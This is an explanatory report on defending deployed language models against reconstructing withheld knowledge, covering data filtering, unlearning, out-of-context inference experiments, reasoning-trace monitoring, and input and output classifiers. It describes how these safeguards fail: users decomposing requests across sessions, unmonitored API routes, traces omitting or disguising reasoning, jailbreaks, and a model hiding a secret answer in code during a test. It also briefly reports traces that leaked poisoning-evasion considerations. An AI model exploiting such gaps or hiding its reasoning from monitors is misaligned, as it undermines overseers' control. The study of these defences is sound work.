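# Runtime defences against AI systems reconstructing restricted knowledge

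## How can a model state knowledge that was withheld from it?

*Restricted knowledge* is information that a developer or data owner means to withhold from some or all users of a large language model. For example, a developer may not want its model to help anyone grow a dangerous pathogen, and a hospital that runs an assistant on its own files may not want it to disclose one patient's records to another. Even if a fact was never stated in the model's training data, or the model was trained not to state it, the model may still work it out from material the developer left in. *Reconstruction* means producing restricted knowledge from permitted or leftover pieces instead of recalling it whole.

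Developers build some protections against this into the model during training. Others, called *runtime safeguards*, act while people are using the deployed system. The best-known runtime safeguard is *trace monitoring*, in which a person or another model reads the *reasoning trace* for signs of trouble. The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that many current models write before they answer. It is an obvious place to look for a model piecing together withheld knowledge, but this can also happen elsewhere, and there developers need other safeguards.

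### Withholding knowledge before deployment

The most thorough way to withhold knowledge from a model is to filter the restricted material out of its training data, so that the model never learns it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in, since they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. A classifier marked the medical tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in a large collection of educational web pages. The researchers then trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters that either learned nothing from the marked tokens or had them blanked out. The largest model trained with blanked-out tokens was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were dropped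 instead, the equivalent fraction was around one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering made them slightly worse at biology but did not affect their performance in less related subjects.

Those results are strong, but they come from small models. The classifier was good but imperfect, with an F1 score of 0.894 on web text, where 1 would mean that it caught every medical token and nothing else. Rathi and Radford also point out that some text improves a model's grasp of a subject without obviously containing knowledge of it. They cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, which unexpectedly learned basic French from stray French phrases in them.

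Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. One standard technique, RMU, retrains the model until its internal representation of the unwanted text points in a random direction, while leaving its handling of other text alone. Further training easily undoes this. When Rathi and Radford retrained their largest models on medical text, the unlearned model needed only a thirteenth as much text to catch up with the unfiltered model as the one trained with medical content blanked out.

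*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that, in models that reason in writing, standard unlearning methods appear successful at first but leave sensitive information in the reasoning trace, and that they also worsen performance on hard mathematics and science questions. *REDaCT* (2026) includes reconstruction in its definition of the task, requiring unlearning to stop the forgotten information from being "revealed or indirectly reconstructed through reasoning traces". *Position* (2026), which criticises researchers' loose use of the word "unlearning", argues more broadly that a model's silence about the forgotten examples is weak evidence that unlearning worked. What the model learned from those examples can remain, for instance as a reasoning skill or as a fact that it states when someone rephrases the question.

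Refusal training, the last of the three methods, teaches the model to decline requests but leaves the knowledge in place. Rathi and Radford cite many studies in which people recovered it with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer what it was trained to refuse) or a little further training. Refusal training does combine well with filtering. After identical refusal training, the blanked-out model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals on other subjects. But filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer can't use filtering to permit one and block the other.

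### Four routes back

Suppose that a navigation company gives every city in its database a code number and treats the list matching codes to names as confidential. City 50337 is Paris. That one match is the restricted knowledge, and this withheld city is about as harmless an example as one could ask for. A user can still end up with the name in four ways:

- Scattered hints. The training data never stated the match, but they contained thousands of distances between City 50337 and other places. Someone asks the model what the city is and it answers "Paris", with no visible steps. Researchers call this *out-of-context reasoning*: the model infers something from facts spread through its training data without writing the steps down.
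- Written derivation. The model works through a few distances in its reasoning trace. The city lies so far from Santiago and so far from Sydney, which puts it in western Europe, which makes Paris likely.
- Lookup. The model searches the company's files and finds an old invoice with the code and the name side by side. Nothing needs inferring.
- Assembly by the user. The user asks on Monday how far City 50337 is from Santiago, on Tuesday how far from Sydney, on Wednesday how far from Tokyo. Then the user draws three circles on a globe and looks at where they cross. The system never produced the name at all. Splitting a forbidden task into requests that each look permissible is known as *decomposition*.

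Trace monitoring is best suited to written derivation. Of the four cases, scattered hints are the strangest and have the most direct experimental evidence.

### The unknown-city experiment

Treutlein and colleagues (2024) first raised the worry about scattered hints in *Connecting the Dots*, which is also the source of the withheld city example. They asked whether deleting every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data really removes it, since indirect evidence for it may remain in many other documents.

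The researchers picked five large cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and gave each a random five-digit code. For each coded city they wrote 5,045 short training examples, each stating one distance or compass direction, such as the distance between City 50337 and Santiago. The known cities in these examples were all at least 2,000 km from the coded one, so that the model could not identify the city from a near neighbour. The researchers also added random noise of up to 200 km to the distances, in case the model had memorised the true figures. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a finished OpenAI model, by training it a little further on all 25,225 examples. None of the examples asked which city a code stood for or which country it was in.

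When the researchers then asked for the city's name, GPT-3.5 answered correctly 56% of the time across ten fine-tuned copies. When they asked for a common local food and offered five options, with the four wrong ones from neighbouring countries, the model put 57% of its probability on the right one, compared with 20% for random guessing. The food question matters for filter design because a correct answer reveals the city without naming it. GPT-4 did much better on the same questions.

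In another test, GPT-3.5 was given up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt but was not allowed to reason in writing. It did no better than its baseline. So the fine-tuned model probably made the inference during training, rather than by recalling distances and doing geometry when it was asked the question. At that point, there was no request for a runtime safeguard to inspect.

In another task, each training example recorded one flip of a named coin, and the model had to tell whether the coin landed on one side 70% or 80% of the time. Getting this right nine times in ten takes at least 122 flips, so a few examples would not be enough. When asked directly, every model leaned towards 80%, whichever coin it had trained on. But the models trained on the 80% coin leaned more strongly, and the researchers could use that difference to correctly sort 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight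 copies of GPT-4 by the coin they had trained on.

In the function task, the training examples gave inputs and outputs of 19 functions with meaningless names. No example contained a definition, but after training GPT-3.5 could write Python definitions for most of the simple ones and could work out a function's input from its output. It could even define the function that adds 883, yet it defined the one that subtracts 1 correctly about 65% of the time and showed no sign of being able to define the one that adds 5. The researchers had several guesses about the reason for this difference but no explanation.

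This unevenness appears in all the tasks. Fine-tuned on distances to Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered that the city was Istanbul, because its earlier training had strongly biased it towards the more famous city. The main experiment therefore used only very famous cities. The prompts helped too, since each opened with a notice that the assistant worked for a GPS company that encodes real cities under ID numbers. This told the model that there was a puzzle and what type of answer to give. Nobody will provide such a hint for a fact missing from a biology corpus. In a task without this help, which mixed two functions and named neither, GPT-3.5 did better than chance but still poorly.

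Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this in settings that matter for safety, which would require far more complex inference. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that they gave to both, and both models are now several generations old. They cautioned that the two may differ in more than size, so the result is only weak evidence that the ability improves with scale, though such a trend would be worrying.

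### What later experiments found

Berglund and colleagues had already shown a simpler form of out-of-context reasoning in 2023. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts that their model, trained on the statement that a fictional chatbot named Pangolin speaks German, answered in German when addressed as Pangolin. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) lists later, odder results. One model described its own code as insecure after training on examples of insecure code, and another behaved in general as if it came from the 19th century after training on 19th-century bird names. Models can evidently learn things from fine-tuning data that nobody stated in it. However, these examples all concern the model's own behaviour, and most restricted knowledge is about other things.

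Models do much worse at inferring facts about the world. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, invented people with names like ReverentDawn and trained open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on statements about their birth years. For example, a model would learn that one person was born in 2000 and, separately, that a second person was born in the same year, and would then have to give the second person's birth year. The main test model scored 5%, which is chance with twenty possible years. It scored 100% when both statements were in the prompt. Training on the two statements side by side raised the score without the prompt from 5% to 6%.

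GPT-3.5 presumably found Paris where these models could not combine two facts partly because it is larger. Its evidence was also far more redundant, with thousands of distances rather than a few phrasings of each fact. And it had already learned about Paris, including its location and food, so fine-tuning only had to attach a new label to the city. Restricted facts with many overlapping traces and a well-known answer are therefore the main concern. Hu and colleagues also found that training the model to write out the relevant birth years before answering made it better at judging whether two people shared one. This is useful to a defender because a trace monitor can read the written steps.

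In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a case where the facts were in the training data and the clues were in the prompt. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots, showed it sample replies in the style of one of them, and asked for that chatbot's name. GPT-4o recognised Pangolin, which replies in German, but mostly failed to recognise the bot that always answers yes-or-no questions wrongly or the bot that favours words beginning with a vowel. After seeing the vowel-heavy replies, it was less likely to give the right name than before.

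The inferred fact may also be false. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested five models and traced correct and false inferences to the same mechanism. In both cases, the model learns to associate two concepts and extends the association, whether or not one causes the other. A user cannot tell from the answer alone whether a fact reconstructed this way is true.

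### Can a capable model rederive what the filter removed?

The dispute goes beyond whether models can piece together withheld knowledge from scattered hints. Even if today's models are bad at silent inference, a strong enough reasoner with time to think might not need the hints.

Sceptics of filtering point out that people once derived all of the withheld knowledge themselves. Dangerous chemistry relies on the same principles as other chemistry, so a model that understands reactions and equipment well enough to help a chemist already has most of the parts. Textbooks, news reports and novels supply an outline of what is missing. A developer can't remove the model's ability to put the parts together, because the model needs that ability for every legitimate problem. If the sceptics are right, any model capable enough to be worth selling can reconstruct withheld knowledge.

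The counterargument to the idea that a model could work out withheld knowledge by reasoning is that people learned it from experiments, most of which failed. Those experiments showed them which conditions work, which step ruins the batch and what the published account left out. More reasoning does not produce those results. A developer who filters out whole subject areas instead of single recipes may therefore leave even a capable model with too little to reason from. However, that model would also be unable to help people with legitimate questions in those subjects.

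Kalai and Vempala (2024) distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones, as *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) explains. A model has to have seen an arbitrary fact, such as the year a novel came out, but it can work out a systematic fact, such as one number being smaller than another, from rules. Most confidential records are arbitrary, so even a very intelligent model cannot deduce a stranger's date of birth. But the name behind City 50337 is also arbitrary, and GPT-3.5 recovered it because the distances tied the code to the systematic facts of geography. An arbitrary fact is safe only if nothing connected to it by a rule stays in the data.

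Scientific discoveries, Uzunoglu and colleagues argue, fit neither category. They sit on a frontier of statements that the training data make plausible without settling. Let γ be the average probability that a frontier statement which the model produces is true. Then for every false statement there the model produces, in expectation,

γ / (1 − γ)

true ones. At γ = 1/2 that is one truth per falsehood; at γ = 0.1 it is one truth per nine. The researchers fine-tuned models on materials science and on DNA regulation and counted exact matches with results dated after the models' knowledge cutoff. There were matches, and there were more of them when more of the training facts appeared exactly once, a property that statisticians use to estimate how much truth a sample has missed. So models can state true things that nobody ever told them. They did it, however, after training on plenty of data from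 the same field, which is just what a broad filter takes away.

A high ratio of wrong answers to right ones should favour the defender when answers are hard to check. Someone who receives nine wrong laboratory procedures for each right one has to try them to find the one that works. The ratio helps little in software or mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

A cleaner test would take a model that knows nothing after some date and ask it what came next. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a candidate, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the bigger question behind the project is whether such a model can anticipate later discoveries. The article mentions a suggestion by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to train a model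 on text up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity. This was an ambition rather than a result when the article appeared.

For now, the sceptics of filtering seem right about subjects that can mostly be worked out from theory, and its defenders seem right about practical laboratory skills. The boundary will move as models improve, and nobody can be very confident about where it lies, because none of the experiments above withheld a dangerous fact from a frontier model and then asked the model for it. Filtering can still be worthwhile if it only makes derivation longer. The model will then probably have to write down its steps, and someone can catch the derivation in progress if the trace is an honest record of the work, which it is not always. This does not help against hints absorbed in training, or against lookup, since a model ignorant of a subject can still read a document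 about it.

### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a user asks the navigation company's assistant for a typical dish in City 50337. A safeguard can act only on the information available to it, which depends on where it is placed in the process.

| Stage | What happens | What can act there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account | The user logs in | *Trusted access*, a programme that loosens some safeguards for vetted users |
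| Input | The question about the dish arrives | An input filter, which reads the request; a *stateful monitor*, which judges it together with earlier requests |
| Reasoning | The model works out the city in writing, or has the answer without any steps | Trace monitoring, which reads the written steps; an *activation probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical states instead of its text |
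| Tool calls | The model searches the web or the company's files | Limits on which sources it can reach and what it can bring back |
| Answer | The model writes "boeuf bourguignon" | An *output filter*, a classifier that reads the answer and can block it; an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request |
| User | The user puts the dish together with last week's distances | Nothing directly; a stateful monitor might have noticed the pattern earlier |

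Real use is less orderly than this sequence. A model that can search alternates between reasoning and tool calls, often many times, and each document it fetches is new input that the input filter never checked. The answer in this case is also hard for an output filter to catch, because the name of a French dish is secret only when paired with the code number in the question. An exchange classifier checks the question and answer together.

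Runtime defences work only if the developer runs the model. Rathi and Radford note that developers can use classifiers on inputs, outputs and internal states if they offer access only through an API, which connects users to a model on the developer's own machines. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without these classifiers. Rathi and Radford add that jailbreaks that took few resources to find have defeated such defences even behind an API.

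Each of these safeguards can make two kinds of error. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases that it lets through, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of legitimate cases that it blocks or flags. Neither rate is very informative without the other. The navigation company could protect City 50337 perfectly by blocking every question about food, but its customers would soon switch to another assistant.

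## What does monitoring the model's reasoning catch and miss?

A trace monitor is usually a second language model that is told what to look for and flags anything suspicious. The developer decides what happens after a flag. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere suggest in a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), that the system could block the response, replace it with a safer one or send it for closer review. They add that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful where the model can easily produce another response.

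OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's current flagship model, compares three monitors that read different material. A trace-only monitor sees the request and the model's reasoning. An action-only monitor sees the request, the tool calls and their results, and the final output, but not the reasoning. A full-context monitor, which OpenAI uses on its deployed model, sees both the reasoning and the actions. A monitor can spot many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning, but it often can't spot reconstruction that way. For example, the answer "boeuf bourguignon" looks harmless unless the monitor sees that the model named Paris in its reasoning before reaching that answer.

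A monitor can read the whole trace before the system releases the answer, which makes the user wait, or it can run alongside the model, in which case it may step in only after the user has seen part of the answer. Stepping in late often fails to protect restricted knowledge, because disclosure can't be undone the way a deleted file can be restored from a backup.

### Why long derivations end up in writing

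Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's reasoning to appear in its trace. Some tasks are too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning, and on others it tends to write it out even though it doesn't need to. Defenders can rely more on the first reason, because further training may weaken the tendency behind the second.

The need to write out reasoning comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models. To produce one token, a transformer passes the text so far up through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the results of those below. Researchers call this a *forward pass*. A result from a high layer can reach a low layer only as a written token, which enters at the bottom with the rest of the text on the next pass. The reasoning trace therefore serves as working memory, and any chain of steps too long for the stack has to go through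 it.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, worked out how long a chain can get before it has to surface. They break a model's computation into simple operations on one or two numbers, such as an addition, and count the longest sequence in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Operations that run side by side add nothing to the count. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, the longest unwritten sequence is at most

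11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

operations, where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum text length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations, so a longer prompt gives the model hardly any more room for unwritten reasoning. Writing a token gives it a lot more, because the count then starts again from zero.

Other designs would weaken the argument. A recurrent network passes its internal state from one token to the next, so its unwritten chains of computation can grow with the length of the text instead of the logarithm of the length. Some experimental models feed their internal state back in as the next step of reasoning instead of writing words. If nobody can read those states, the whole chain of thought becomes one long unwritten computation. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes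 a stricter rule for which points in a computation count as readable. Roughly, the model must produce text there, must have learned to do so from human-understandable material, and must not have been altered to use that text as a code for something else. By this measure, the opaque serial depth of open-weight models has grown slowly in recent years and would probably keep growing slowly if developers only made standard transformers bigger. Switching to models that reason in internal states could increase it greatly.

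The argument for combining trace monitoring with data filtering is that a model trained without the restricted knowledge would have to work it out by reasoning, which will probably show in the trace, while recall may not show at all. The argument is good, but the evidence for it comes from mathematics problems and medical diagnoses, not from models deprived of dangerous knowledge.

A limit on the number of steps doesn't limit how much a model gets done in them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Astra on competition mathematics with no written reasoning. OpenAI reports the result as a time horizon, which is how long a problem would take a human if the model solves problems of that length half the time. Astra's was 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would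 inflate the figure. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If both the time horizon and the claim about depth are right, Astra gets far more done in roughly the same number of steps.

So the threshold moves, and a developer can't work it out from the model's architecture. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that developers need to test which dangerous things a model can do without reasoning in writing. For restricted knowledge, that would mean forbidding the model to write out its reasoning and then asking it for the withheld facts. The argument for relying on monitoring doesn't cover any facts it still gets right.

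### Reasoning that the answer needs

Even when a model has to write a trace, the trace may not help a reader much. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates *legibility*, whether a reader can follow the trace, from *coverage*, whether the trace contains the reasoning that led to the answer. The depth argument shows only that some information has to pass through the written tokens, so it guarantees neither legibility nor coverage.

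In earlier studies, researchers put a hint in a multiple-choice question, and models often followed the hint but gave some other reason in the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) recounts an argument by Emmons and colleagues (2025) that these failures occurred on questions the model could answer without a trace. On such questions, the model may already have its answer and write a justification afterwards. Emmons and colleagues argued that a trace should be monitorable when the model needs it to reach the answer.

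Bürger and colleagues tested this with tasks where they first showed that the trace was necessary. In one, they gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, patient records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They first made it answer immediately, and counted the trace as necessary if the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time, because it could hardly have settled on that diagnosis in advance. They then removed one detail from the record, such as the patient's sex, and compared batches of 1,000 traces written with and without it.

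Let p₁ be the rate of correct diagnoses with the detail and p₀ the rate without it. The detail must then have influenced at least

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers. If removing it lowers the rate from 50% to 40%, for instance, at least a fifth of the correct answers owed something to it. The true share can be higher, since the detail may also have played a part in answers that the model could have reached some other way.

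The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never included either as a reason. Another language model judged the traces, and it did not count mentions that only copied out the record, which the models often did at the start. In a second set of records with 48 possible diagnoses, the traces also tended to omit the influence of sex and age.

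The details influenced the diagnosis mostly by changing the written reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention them. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the influence could instead have come at the last moment, after the necessary reasoning was over. They took traces written without the detail, put the detail back into the prompt while holding the reasoning fixed, and made the model answer at the point where it had settled on a diagnosis. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. The researchers don't know how the details changed the reasoning without being mentioned. They studied harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the result applies to frontier models.

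The case for monitoring derivations still holds even if monitoring misses the effect of a patient's sex on a diagnosis. That effect can be small and spread across many points without the model thinking about it, whereas deriving a withheld procedure presumably takes many consecutive steps on the withheld subject itself. Bürger and colleagues put this situation at the top of their scale of necessity and expect the trace to become monitorable, provided that nobody has trained the model to hide its reasoning and the text stays readable. They think Emmons and colleagues very probably tested this situation, and those tests found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability.

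In a similar test, OpenAI gave Astra software tasks and secretly asked it to also solve an unrelated mathematics problem and hide the answer in its code. The researchers chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that it could not solve them without writing out its reasoning. Astra solved them, but a full-context monitor detected this every time. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always failed some problems that it could usually solve when they were its only task.

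That result is about as good as monitoring gets, but the monitor's task was easy. It was told to look for irrelevant mathematics, which stands out in a software project. Forbidden chemistry inside a long, legitimate chemistry problem would stand out much less, and the monitor would need to know enough chemistry to tell the two apart.

### The four routes as they appear in a trace

When a model has inferred a fact from scattered hints during training, its reasoning trace shows little, because the inference has already been made. A reasoning model asked for a dish from City 50337 might write "City 50337 is Paris" before discussing the food, or it might discuss the food without identifying the city. It might also write a plausible derivation that played no part in the answer. A monitor could catch the statement "City 50337 is Paris", but only if it had been told that this pairing was confidential.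 The company therefore has to give the monitor the list it is trying to protect, or at least a rule such as "flag any code number matched to a place name".

Monitoring works best when the model writes out a long derivation. The monitor can often flag reasoning that is narrowing towards one city before the model reaches the name. It can do this without having the secret, because the direction of the reasoning is suspicious enough. A short derivation gives less warning. As models learn to do more in a single forward pass, some derivations that are long today will become short, and the monitor will have only the conclusion to check.

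With lookup, the trace usually contains the model's reason for searching, and the search query appears in the tool call. "Find the client list for City 50337" is easy to flag. But a model may come across the revealing invoice while searching for something else, and nothing in its reasoning before the search would look wrong. A trace-only monitor cannot notice what the search returned, because that requires reading the retrieved document.

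The monitor is almost useless when users assemble the restricted knowledge themselves. If someone asks how far City 50337 is from Tokyo, the model reasons only about that distance. The trace is complete, legible and honest, but it contains just one innocent piece, which the user combines with others in their head or in another program. OpenAI's own analysis of cyber threats includes the case of a user who can combine permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole. Better traces would not help, and linking requests across accounts is a separate problem.

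The necessity argument also does not cover harms that require no reasoning. Korbak and colleagues say it remains an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. Disclosing confidential records often does not, because the model only has to repeat a line from a file, such as a patient's diagnosis.

### Refusals with the answer inside

A model's reasoning trace can also leak restricted knowledge. The model may work through a dangerous request in its trace, decide that it shouldn't help, and finish with a refusal. Anyone who checks only the answer would miss the leak.

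*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares the safety of reasoning traces and final answers in 15 reasoning models, including versions of Gemini and Claude. The researchers gave each model about 41,000 prompts, mostly harmful requests and jailbreaks from public collections. Two other language models scored the trace and the answer separately on twenty safety principles, from 1 for no concern to 5 for a severe violation. The researchers called it a *leak* if the trace scored 4 or more on some principle and the answer did not. They called the reverse, a harmless-looking trace followed by a harmful answer, an *escape*.

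In one leak, the model GLM-Z1-9B was asked about poisoning someone's food. Its reasoning trace covered practical considerations, including how to avoid detection, before the model refused and suggested contacting a crisis hotline.

On average, reasoning traces were more severe than answers for all 15 models, but the gaps were tiny. The largest was 0.0278 points on the five-point scale, for Gemini-Pro-3.1. Most responses scored low at both stages, so the averages mostly reflect harmless text. Serious cases were rare and were most common in three small open models. Still, a gap in the same direction in every model is hard to attribute to chance, and even rare leaks matter when a user can ask as often as they like.

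*More Sail than Ballast*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that reasoning models produce harmful detail even on sensitive but legitimate topics. When explaining the chemical background of lewisite, a chemical weapon, models analysed its synthesis in their reasoning without recognising the danger. A history student could receive restricted knowledge this way without asking for it.

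The long derivation that helps a monitor detect reconstruction also shows anyone else who can read it how to reach the restricted knowledge. If the navigation assistant shows its reasoning, the refusal "I can't identify that city" is worthless when Paris appears in the reasoning above it. Reasoning traces therefore need their own filter before they reach users, widely accessible logs or outside tools.

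Existing filters are not very good at judging reasoning traces. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guardrail models, which are classifiers for unsafe content, on the prompts, traces and answers of four reasoning models. The guardrails found traces substantially harder to judge than prompts or answers, and they also struggled to identify the passage that made a text unsafe. This is perhaps because traces digress, include bad ideas that the model goes on to reject, and may spread a dangerous explanation over several pages. *HarmThoughts* (2026) provides more detailed data for training and testing such filters. It labels every sentence of a trace by whether it moves the model towards or away from complying with a harmful request. A filter that could do this reliably might cut a trace where it turns towards compliance, instead of hiding all of it.

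An alternative to monitoring is to stop the model from writing harmful things. Li and colleagues adjusted a model's internal states while it ran, pushing them away from patterns associated with unsafe text. In the best case, this cut unsafe reasoning by 77.2% on prompts held back for testing. One 7-billion-parameter model produced 40.8% fewer unsafe outputs on average and kept 97.7% of its accuracy on general benchmarks. *More Sail than Ballast* instead proposes training the model with rewards for safety, helpfulness and faithful reasoning.

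Both approaches could undermine the monitor. Korbak and colleagues warn that training a model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning may make the trace a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. The model may continue its dangerous reasoning but describe it in more acceptable words. They expect developers who show traces to the public to face legal and reputational pressure to train models this way, so they make no recommendation for or against visible traces. Rewarding faithfulness might offset the danger, but it requires a way to measure faithfulness, and Bürger's results suggest that a trace can easily omit something that influenced the model.

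It seems safer to let the monitor read the raw trace and give the user a filtered copy, a summary or nothing. This makes it harder for businesses that build on someone else's model to monitor it themselves, because they see only what the developer passes on. During UK AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

### OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra

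The most detailed public account of trace monitoring in a deployed product concerns Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI calls this misalignment monitoring and uses it in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the Responses API, an interface that lets other companies' software use the model. The monitor reads the model's trace, its actions and the conversation, looking for signs that the model is going beyond what the user wanted, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission or deleting things without being asked.

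The misalignment monitor's purpose limits its value against reconstruction. It is meant to catch Astra acting on its own initiative, for example by digging through a hospital's files. When a user asks for restricted knowledge and Astra derives it, the model is doing what the user wanted, so the monitor may not flag it. OpenAI has a separate misuse monitor for dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes the misalignment monitor as covering all external use in which Astra uses tools, so it may not cover a derivation done without a tool call.

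The monitor runs asynchronously, so Astra keeps working while the monitor reads. When the monitor detects a potentially severe problem, the system can automatically pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user can then review an explanation and the model's actions and decide whether to resume, with the monitor still on. Some conversations cannot resume, including API conversations that the system stops. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI says that the monitor may miss problems and that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

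OpenAI does not apply the monitor when customers connect through the Chat Completions API, another interface to the same model, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. That reason makes sense if the concern is an agent acting on hidden plans, but it is less reassuring for restricted knowledge, which a model can disclose in plain text without using a tool.

Some Responses API customers send self-contained requests, without a stored chain of thought or a continuous connection. The monitor still reads these requests and can send alerts, but they carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the system can't join them into one trajectory or automatically pause the conversation. If someone asked for the distances from City 50337 to Santiago, Sydney and Tokyo in three such requests, the monitor would read three unconnected traces, each about a single distance.

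## Can filters stop an answer assembled while the model runs?

Unlike trace monitoring, a filter does not depend on the model writing down its reasoning. Each filter scores a request, an answer or the model's internal state, and the system blocks whatever scores above a threshold. If a model has inferred from its training data that City 50337 is Paris, without writing out the inference, a filter can still block the word "Paris" before it reaches the user. But it is hard to distinguish this answer from harmless ones that contain the same word.

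Anthropic has published the most detailed account of how such filters are built and how they fail. Its first system, from January 2025, had one filter for requests and another for answers. Its successor, a year later, checks requests and answers together, along with the model's internal states. Both are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Filters on the request

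Teaching an input filter where to draw the line is difficult, because dangerous questions about chemistry share most of their vocabulary with homework.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a set of written rules they call a constitution. The rules name forbidden content, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model not trained to refuse then generated requests covering every rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers created more examples by translating and rephrasing these and adding known jailbreak techniques, and had another model generate new attacks. They added harmless requests from contractors and fine-tuned a language model to distinguish forbidden from permitted content.

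If a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new training data without waiting for examples from real users. Rules about what to allow matter as much as rules about what to block, because without examples of permitted content the filter learns to block the whole subject. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an input filter with open weights developed outside Anthropic, takes the same approach. Its rules also list legitimate contexts to allow, including journalism, legal discussion and support for victims.

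Rules of this kind suit dangerous subjects better than confidential records, because no general rule about medicine picks out one patient. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGON*, built an input filter for specific people whose information a model is supposed to have forgotten. It gives each request the score

EM + max sim(e, eᵤ)

EM is 1 if the request names a protected person and 0 otherwise. The request's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, is e, and each eᵤ is the embedding of a stored question about the protected material. The filter finds the stored question most similar to the request and adds that similarity to the score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system adds instructions to the prompt to steer the model away from the protected information. The store leaves out the answers so that someone who breaks into it learns less.

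A hospital could use such a filter to block questions about a named patient. Someone who asks about "the man in bed four with the rare blood disorder" might get past it, since the request contains no name and may not resemble any stored question.

Even with better matching, an input filter would still face the larger problem of predicting the answer from the request. A history student's honest question can lead a model to write out dangerous detail. A user can also scatter fragments of a forbidden request through a long, harmless text, so that the request becomes recognisable only when the model puts them together.

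### Filters on the answer

An output filter reads what the model wrote, so it doesn't matter how innocent the request looked. The simplest version would wait for the complete answer, but chatbot users expect to see text as the model produces it. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a streaming filter, which gives a new score after every token.

The score predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful. During training, the filter makes this prediction after the first token, again after the second, and so on through the text. In use, the system stops the answer at the first token where the score passes the threshold. It cannot reverse that decision, so one mistaken score is enough to cut off a good answer. It also cannot withdraw text it has already shown. One tester appeared to have defeated the whole system, but Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a bug in the software around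 the classifier, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. Over more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. The prototype also refused far too many legitimate requests to be usable, so the researchers built a more practical version that blocks questions about chemical weapons. In automated tests, the model guarded by this version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without filters. The new version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.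 The human testing was done on the prototype and the increase in refusals was measured on the later version, so these results don't show that either system was both robust and practical.

### Reading the request and the answer together

An output filter that reads only the answer can't interpret it if its meaning depends on the request. For example, if a user asks for a dish from City 50337, the filter receives the name of the dish but not the question.

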